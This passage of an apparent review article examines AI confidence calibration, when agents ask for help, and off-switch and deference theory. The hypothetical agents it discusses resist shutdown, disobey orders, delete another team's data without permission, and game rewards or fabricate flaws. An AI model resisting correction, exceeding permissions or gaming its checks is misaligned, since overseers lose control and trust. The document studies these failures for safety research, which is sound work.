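| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Yax and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights to each model and a probe at the end of the network. Before the model answered, the probe read the activations and produced a confidence between 0 and 1. Training then reduced the average of (confidence − accuracy)² over tens of thousands of questions, without using consistency as a target. The researchers held out whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

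Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (r = 0.04, where 1 is perfect). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and every set of questions. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of asking the models for a percentage.

That average conceals a serious weakness. On unfamiliar medical topics, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right on questions it reliably got right, but far too high on many that it reliably got wrong. On many questions, the model kept choosing the same wrong option, so its accuracy was below the 25% expected from random guessing, but its confidence never fell below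 25%.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, probably because the arithmetic test was much closer to its training material. The only held-out task was multiplying a number by a single digit, and the training included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine questions, their confidence followed consistency instead. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

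Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely lost the ability to track accuracy. Yax and colleagues interpret the two abilities as different kinds of self-knowledge. In their view, the model tracks consistency by reading a property of its own state, which is available for any question. It tracks accuracy by learning from past results which topics it does well on, much as an outside observer could.

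Neither gives an overseer much information that only the model has. An overseer can record past results from outside the model, and can measure consistency by asking the question repeatedly. The probe's main advantage is that it gives a similar estimate without generating an answer.

This matters most for confident errors. The first and third rows of the table above have identical consistency, so a confidence signal that depends only on consistency must give both answers the same score. No threshold will let the right answer through and stop the wrong one. Sampling the question a hundred times won't help, since 97 of the answers will agree in both cases. Agreement shows that a belief is firm, as it does among the people who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but a model can learn a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues suggest that such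 errors may not be detectable from the inside at all.

Consistency is still a useful signal. A competent model's consistent answers are mostly right, so reviewers who check the inconsistent ones will find many errors. But most of the remaining errors will be ones the model made confidently.

These results come from small, compressed models that were not allowed to reason, and larger models may do better. There is some evidence that reasoning doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found highly confident fabrications across models and tasks, and another in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors while reviewing them.

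### How often leading models guess

The most capable models still differ greatly in how often they answer when they should decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

so it leaves out everything the model got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores questions that the model declines.

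In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50% at maximum effort. OpenAI's next models did worse at maximum effort, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

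A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, while the published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. About one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's answers is therefore wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. An overseer who treats an answer as a sign that the model knows would be misled much more often by Claude Opus 5.5.

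A low rate doesn't prove that a model monitors itself well, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The figures also don't show how many of the questions Carbon declined it could have answered correctly. A model with a high rate may still accurately estimate its chances of being right, but answer anyway because answering is rewarded.

The act-or-ask rule explains why it might. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, L and c are both 0, so the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. Yax and colleagues attribute part of models' overconfidence to training and evaluation of this kind. Under the net score, L equals G and the threshold rises to 0.5. A model tuned to that threshold would still answer when it was 60% sure, far below the 0.93 threshold that suits a task where the loss from an error is 20 times the gain from a right answer. In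 the firm's overall ranking of models, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the total and avoiding wrong guesses for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The Gemini results also suggest that the tendency to guess can change quickly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, an older model in the series. The firm has since removed some questions and added others, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but these changes are unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

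### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli tested the decision more directly, by asking 20 models to stand by their answers or take them back. The battery has 524 questions in six areas, including learning made-up words, judging what other people believe and comparing numbers such as 0.000999 and 0.00100. In five of the six areas, the model answers, then chooses to keep or withdraw the answer, and then chooses whether to bet on it. The main measure is

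P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones scores 35 percentage points, while a model that withdraws all or none of its answers scores zero.

Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly every answer, whether it was right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it had answered every question correctly in four of the areas. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 39 points, but it ranged from 8 points in one area to 93 in another, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of how the model will do on another. Larger models weren't reliably better. On the questions about judging one's own knowledge, the gap grew with size among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, shrank among the Qwen models and stayed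 flat among Google's Gemma models.

Cacioli's results suggest that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will withdraw its mistakes. The correlation between accuracy and self-monitoring was only 0.16. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, but a true inversion would make the correlation strongly negative. Some models did rank very differently on the two measures. GLM-5 came first for accuracy and ninth for self-monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy and second for self-monitoring.

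Six questions in the battery were designed to make a wrong answer look right. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, and they kept and bet on every answer, so a reviewer who looked only at withdrawn answers would have seen none of these errors. Six questions is a very small sample, but the result fits what Yax and colleagues found by a different method.

The sixth area tested when models ask for help. On each question, a model could answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for at most half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers without using that information to decide when to seek help. The scoring could also explain this behavior, because answering directly was the better choice whenever a model had more than an even chance of being right. Claude Sonnet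 4.6 earned 91% of the available credit, so it was probably right to answer directly on most questions. The test can't show whether it would ask more often if a wrong answer carried a real penalty.

Cacioli asked each model each question only once. Shifting the cut-offs by five percentage points would move nine or ten of the 20 models to a different group. The models are also older than the current leading ones.

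### Robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers have gone further than most in tying a system's confidence to its decision to ask for help. The best-known system is KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented in 2023. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps as multiple-choice options and gives each a probability. KnowNo discards the unlikely options. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

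KnowNo sets the cut-off with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The researchers first collect practice situations in which they know the right option, and record a score for each, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. Suppose there are 99 situations and they want the robot to keep the right option at least 90% of the time. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It would keep both the plastic bowl, at 0.50, and the metal one, at 0.35, so it asks.

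This method is attractive because it doesn't need the model's probabilities to be calibrated. If they are poor, the cut-off becomes looser, more options remain and the robot asks more often. However, the 90% guarantee is an average over new situations that resemble the practice ones. The success rate can be lower in some kinds of situation, and the guarantee can fail when the robot moves to a different kitchen. A robot can also meet the 90% target even if all its errors occur when only one option remains and it acts confidently without asking.

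Kaiqu Liang and colleagues developed the approach in *Introspective Planning* (2024). Their system stores worked examples that explain why people judged a plan to be safe and in line with the instructions. When it meets a new task, it retrieves similar examples and uses them to reason about the options before scoring them. Combined with conformal prediction, this reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the statistical guarantee. Liang and colleagues also tested the system on tasks where the obvious plan was unsafe, a problem that a system looking only for ambiguity may miss. For example, if the only bowl on the counter is metal, it's clear which bowl the person means, but the robot still shouldn't put it in the microwave.

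### Doubt about facts and doubt about permission

An action can work as planned even though the agent had no permission to take it, just as the patches in the earlier example passed their tests but leaked passwords. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a shared server, and the agent finds a large folder of old backups that belongs to another team. The agent is 99% sure that its command will delete the folder, and it would write the same command every time it was asked. With G = 1, L = 20 and c = 0.5, the act-or-ask rule gives 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the agent runs the command.

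The calculation has no place for the other team's consent. Let m be the probability that the deletion is permitted, and U the loss if it is not. The condition for acting becomes

pG − (1 − p)L − (1 − m)U > −c

With m = 0.90 and U = 100, the left side is 0.79 − 10 = −9.21, so the agent should ask. An agent that estimates only p behaves as if m were 1.

An agent could estimate m as well, by checking each planned action against its instructions before acting. But the methods of measuring confidence are harder to apply here. A software test can establish whether a command works, but not whether the other team would mind, which may depend on an unwritten rule. Somebody with authority has to label the examples, and those examples will cover only some of the situations that an agent meets. Nobody has yet established whether the pattern that Yax and colleagues found also holds for judgments about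 permission. If it does, training on those labels would give good estimates for similar cases, but in other cases the estimate would mostly reflect how consistently the model judges an action to be allowed. A model that misreads a rule in the same way every time would then report high confidence and delete the backups without asking.

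## Uncertainty about the goal as a reason to defer

The agent on the shared server would ask before deleting the backups only if somebody had told it how much the other team's consent mattered. A more ambitious proposal from alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, is to leave the agent unsure about its whole goal, so that it has its own reason to let people stop it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell bases this design on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

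### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. In their game, an agent is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent has three options:

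- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which gives the human U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which gives U, or switches it off, which gives 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting always gives the larger of U and 0. The agent therefore values waiting at E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over its probabilities. Without the human, it would act if the average value of acting was positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The advantage of deferring is the difference:

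Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or harmful, Δ is greater than zero. Economists know the same result as the value of information: a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by learning something for free.

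Suppose deleting the backups is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Deferring is worth 6, or 4 more than acting, because the human allows the deletion when it is good and prevents it when it is harmful. The act-or-ask rule for factual confidence applies when the gain and loss are known, but this agent doesn't know whether a successful deletion would be a gain.

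Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, the good deletion goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the harmful one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 at e = 0.4, so an agent does better to act without asking if the human errs more often than that. More generally, if the agent assigns the action a probability p of at least 0.5 of being good, the advantage of deferring is 10(1 − p − e). The agent should defer only when the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong.

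| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Advantage of deferring to a perfect human | Advantage if the human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They also let the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring becomes

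Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The last term is what the agent would lose if the switch went off at random. The first term is the gain from the human's knowledge, and it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later dropped these assumptions and showed that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

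Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also show that designers can't simply make an agent very unsure to keep it obedient. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

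### How obedience fades with learning

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that receives a long series of orders. On each turn it can choose among ten actions, and the value of an action depends on ten features that the human cares about to different degrees. The agent doesn't know how much each feature matters to the human, so it estimates this from the orders. It then takes the action that looks best under its estimate, which may not be the one the human ordered.

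If the human always gives the best order, the ideal agent always obeys. If the human sometimes errs, the ideal agent does better than a blindly obedient one, but only by disobeying some orders. In the simulations, its obedience fell as its estimate of the goal improved, until it followed only the best orders. Requiring obedience at that stage would produce worse results.

This is harmless as long as the agent's model of human preferences is correct. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features from the agent's model, it became less obedient than it should have been, and at times did worse than an agent that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient. Suppose the agent on the server has no concept of ownership. If someone tells it to leave a folder alone because another team owns it, it will see the order as an ordinary human mistake.

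Milli and colleagues tested a partial remedy. The agent obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been the first it received. An agent whose model includes the right features would nearly always have obeyed. If the agent often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, so it goes on obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim in the long run for agents that judge when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now.

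### When the starting assumptions are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that a theorem about perfectly specified agents offers little reassurance, because people need an off switch most when the specification is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an agent learns human preferences while trying to satisfy them. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The unknown θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action gives either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the agent expects 2 or 54 from the risky action and prefers it whatever it believes about θ.

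Telling this agent to shut down doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the agent expects at least 2 from going ahead. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. No other case can yield more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. The agent is still uncertain about θ, but that doesn't make it defer, because the error is elsewhere. Carey adds that a wrong prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) can cause the same failure.

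Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown orders raises the average to 0.9, because the human can now stop the faulty version. But a faulty agent will still avoid receiving the order if it finds a way to. Carey also considered rewarding the agent for shutting down with exactly the reward it expects to lose. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

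The obedience check that Milli and colleagues proposed can also fail. Carey describes an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. It sees the human choose that label every time, concludes that its model predicts perfectly, and always carries out the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

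### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about U only from what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, because an agent with another source of information might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. In the backup example, deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. If the agent could read the other team's messages and learn for certain whether the deletion was good, deciding for itself would be worth 6, minus any utility lost by reading them. It would bypass the human whenever that loss was less than 0.5.

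Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a deliberately absurd example. An AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch, so the AI drops the blue theory. If it picks one of the other two, it has an even chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half the possible value. Letting the programmer switch it off is better than either if what people then do would achieve more than half the possible value under whichever theory is true. With a million theories left, people would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, so deferring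 looks attractive.

However, the AI has a better option by its own standard. It can resist shutdown, find out which of the two theories is right, and then make as much of that product as possible, which achieves nearly everything it values. People want none of the three, but the AI cannot learn this from any evidence, because its prior gave every other possibility a probability of zero.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI can stop deferring before it is certain of its goal. It will stop looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find any worth the effort. From then on it acts on the average of its remaining theories, so it behaves like an agent with a fixed goal. A capable AI could foresee this and protect itself from shutdown in advance.

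Russell replied that the example depends on a prior nobody should choose, in which people can only want office supplies. With a broader prior, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also argued that observing is itself an action, so unless the AI is sure that observing is harmless, it has a reason to announce that it plans to keep observing and let people object. Even if the prior excluded people's true preferences, he added, it might include a close substitute that gave them 99.9% of the value, which would probably still leave them far better off than their own efforts would. Finally, he defended learning preferences instead of writing them down, comparing it to proving that a square-root algorithm is correct, which is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.

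Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning preferences is simpler than a full list of them, but expects every rule anyone can currently state to end up far from human values. He thinks a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, which is different from an AI that people can stop. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

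Russell is right that the objection depends on an error somewhere. If the true preferences are among the AI's theories and it interprets the evidence correctly, it would refuse to shut down only when refusing served people. But people want an off switch for cases where one of those conditions fails, and this defence doesn't cover them. The 99.9% figure also assumes that the error would have only small effects, and neither side offers a way to check that in advance. Uncertainty about the goal may still make an agent safer while it has much to learn and people are its best source of information.

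*The Veto Variable* (2026) identifies two conditions for the deference result. The agent's uncertainty about its goal must be calibrated, and the agent must treat human interventions as reasonably rational. Learning can undermine the first condition. An agent tracks its uncertainty to make better decisions, so the uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns, whether or not what it learns is right. Suppose the other team is away and nobody looks at the server. The agent starts with a 60% probability that the deletion is good, and it assumes that each day without a complaint is twice as likely if the other team doesn't mind. After ten quiet days, the odds that the deletion is good have risen from 1.5:1 to 1,536:1. The advantage of deferring to a perfect human has fallen from 4 to about 0.0065, and consulting a human who makes one error in 1,000 decisions is no longer worthwhile. An overseer who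 used the agent's uncertainty as a warning would see it almost disappear just before the agent deleted the backups.

### Designs that stay cautious

Some designs don't depend on doubt about the goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under a few assumptions, such as consistent preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its off button isn't pressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. According to *The Veto Variable*, Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between longer and shorter runs. Other researchers let the agent pursue reward as usual but make it cautious about anything new.

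*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. It assigns probabilities to many models of how the world works and selects the most probable ones, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. The agent also has a mentor, either a person or a system known to be safe. It can let the mentor choose the action when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst-case result, or when every plan has a worst case of zero.

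The agent stays cautious about unprecedented events however much it learns. Take an event E that has never happened, such as the loss of all of a company's data. Alongside the true model of the world, the agent has a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No amount of experience before E happens can therefore make the second model less probable relative to the first. If β is high enough, the second model always stays in the set that the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero.

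The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the starting probability of the true model and c is the starting probability of the second model divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. The designers don't have to define E or know that it is bad, and the agent's results eventually match or exceed the mentor's while it calls on the mentor less and less.

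The guarantee doesn't fully answer Carey, because it requires the agent to include the true world and the mentor's behaviour among the possibilities it considers. A mistake in the reward is less dangerous, since the agent avoids unprecedented events whatever its goal, but omitting the true world from the set of models could invalidate the proof. Cohen and Hutter can make the set large enough to include any computable world, but then the calculations become intractable. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that has happened before or that the mentor causes.

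Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very large loss, −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. With L = 1,000, it would choose a familiar routine worth 0.9 over a new plan with a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of ending in −1,000, because the new plan averages about −9. If even the best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, with a probability that falls from one in 10 at step 1,000 to one in 100 at step 1,000,000.

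Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent learns to perform about as well as its best mentor. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they also gave a rate for this learning. They further proved that only a mentor can trigger an unprecedented event, provided that a short enough computer program could recognise the event. This guarantee does not cover harms that only a long program could recognise, and the ideal version of the agent is again impossible to compute.

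Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid reasoning about every possible world. Their agent meets a series of situations and, in each, either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It never learns how risky an action was. The main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations. L is now a constant that limits how fast the risk can grow. If L is 0.01 and the distance is 0.1, using the mentor's advice from the other situation adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

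Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided. The agent still lacks relevant advice for too many situations, and the small risks add up. The guarantee becomes possible if the agent also knows that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of rules simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then follows the rules that have agreed best with the mentor so far. It asks occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too unlike any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. As the number of steps grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

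The agent asks when its situation is far from those it has received advice about, so it can be sure of the wrong action and still ask. This avoids part of the problem with the quiet days on the server, since silence doesn't count as advice. But the measure of distance must reflect whatever makes a situation dangerous. If the agent doesn't record who owns each folder, two folders of the same age and size may look almost identical to it, and it would then treat permission to delete one as permission to delete the other.

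The guaranteed decline in how often the agent asks questions is also slow. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^(5/6), or 100,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With ten numbers, it grows as T^(41/42), or about 720,000 questions. These are worst-case upper limits, and a real agent might ask far less often.

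In 2024, Plaut and colleagues guaranteed only that the agent would avoid catastrophe, which it might manage without doing anything useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to earning high reward when some mistakes are permanent. To show why the agent needs help, they describe a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which from anything it observes beforehand. Asking solves this only if the mentor knows which action is better, because the guarantee compares the agent with its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is safe enough for some application, it may be better to avoid that application.

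## Self-critique and self-verification

Asking a human mentor takes the mentor's time, so developers usually have a model check its own work first. In self-critique, the model lists the work's faults, and in self-verification, it judges whether the work is correct, often by giving it a score. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often call such checking metacognition, although it only loosely matches what psychologists mean by the term. A model doesn't need privileged access to reread its own text, since another model could read the same text.

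### How the loop works

The model produces an answer, criticises it, and then revises or rejects it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a summary places a story about a quiet king called Steve in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft. The loop can repeat until the critic finds nothing more to fix or the system reaches a limit on rounds.

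The simplest way to get a critique is to prompt a model to look for faults, without changing its weights. The critique then depends on what the model learned earlier. Developers can also train a model to critique using reinforcement learning, in which case it learns to find whatever the score rewards. Either kind of critic can run on the same weights as the model whose work it checks, with its own instructions and a separate conversation. Developers then don't need a second model, but the critic may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it checks.

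### What early critics left unsaid

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate critiques written by people, rather than rewarding them for finding faults. They also trained the same models to write summaries and to answer yes or no to whether a summary had a flaw. Because all these tasks shared one set of weights, the researchers expected the critic to have access to any information about mistakes that the summariser had.

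Researchers tested whether a model's critiques mentioned the flaws it could detect. They had a model write two summaries of the same passage, then picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgment, and the second used its written critiques, with a person judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. Suppose the summaries picked by yes-or-no judgment beat a random summary 60% of the time and those picked by critique beat it 56% of the time. The 4-point gap would mean that the model could detect differences in quality that its critiques didn't convey.

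Saunders and colleagues found such a gap on summaries, and it was about the same size in small and large models. They also found one on logic puzzles, but on addition and reading comprehension the critiques did better than the yes-or-no judgments. Part of the gap on summaries may come from something other than unspoken knowledge of flaws. For example, the model might recognise the writing style of someone who often makes mistakes without having noticed any particular mistake. Still, an empty critique doesn't prove that the model detected nothing, so an overseer could also ask for the yes-or-no judgment. The network's activations may also contain information about errors that the critique omits.

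Critiques did less to improve the answers. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the best, and small models didn't improve at all. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites later work in which simply asking the model again could explain gains that researchers had credited to critique.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that the models they tested often did worse after reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on using the right answer to decide when to stop revising. Even a fairly good critic can lower accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its review fixes 30% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 6 answers and loses 8, so its score falls to 78.

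In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle from a written list, and revised it. Anthropic then trained the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences supplied the reward. The model's criticisms and preferences favoured safe answers because people had written a safety standard into the principles.

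### What newer critics earn rewards for

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs. They began with a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. A verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They multiplied its rating into the reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, however, so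 the rise may partly reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier likes.

The model that wrote the proofs had a different problem. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

0.76 × (score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

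The self-assessment score depends on how closely the model's own score agrees with the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the written analysis. If that rating is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proof writer gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof has failed than for claiming that it is correct, and a higher reward still for fixing it. But its self-assessment is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier misses an error and gives the proof a score of 1, a proof writer that reports the error gets a reward of 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect gets 1. The proof writer and the verifier may well miss the same errors, because the proof writer's training started from the verifier's weights.

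In the last two rounds of training, an automatic process replaced the human scorers. It ran the verifier several times on each new proof and labelled the proof correct if no reported problem was confirmed. A proof with an error that every run missed would therefore enter the training data labelled as correct. Shao and colleagues checked these labels and found that they agreed well with expert judgment.

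Mathematicians gave the finished model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to verify itself in a field where experts agree on what counts as an error.

Moonshot AI used self-critique as a reward in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, for tasks that have no answer key, such as creative writing. The model compares its own answers in pairs against lists of criteria, and its preferences become the reward. The critic keeps learning from tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgment of qualities such as helpfulness and safety too, which may happen, but better results on maths don't establish it.

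A critic can also learn without an answer key, as in *ConsistRM* (2026), which rewards a critic for being consistent with itself. When the researchers rewarded its confidence in each word instead, it became overconfident in wrong outputs and performed worse. Consistency has the same limitation as confidence estimates, though, because a model can be consistently wrong.

In *StraTA* (2026), an agent marks its own problematic steps, and these marks add a small reward on top of the reward for completing the task. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of the marks rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An agent that marks itself might learn to appear to follow its plan without making progress. The researchers had GPT-5.5 audit 400 runs for this behavior and concluded that the self-judgments were reliable in practice. The small weight on the extra reward also limits the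 damage from wrong marks.

Other precautions keep the critic's standard outside the agent's control. *Reward Engine* tests an evaluator on counterexamples, checks every repair against the earlier cases, and freezes the evaluator while it is in use. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends using different models as critics or combining self-critique with outside validation.

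### Does finding mistakes help to find misconduct?

Training for performance could remove checks that an overseer wants. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes criteria for judging an agent's runs. Each criterion has to separate failed runs from successful ones. According to the model's instructions, a criterion that successful runs would also violate "carries no information".

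Choosing criteria by how well they predict success is sensible if the aim is to improve results. But suppose the agent copies passwords into a public file in 30 of 100 successful runs and 30 of 100 failed ones. A criterion against publishing passwords would not predict success, so the system would have reason to drop it. If leaking the passwords helped the agent finish, violations would be more common among the successful runs, and meeting the criterion would predict failure.

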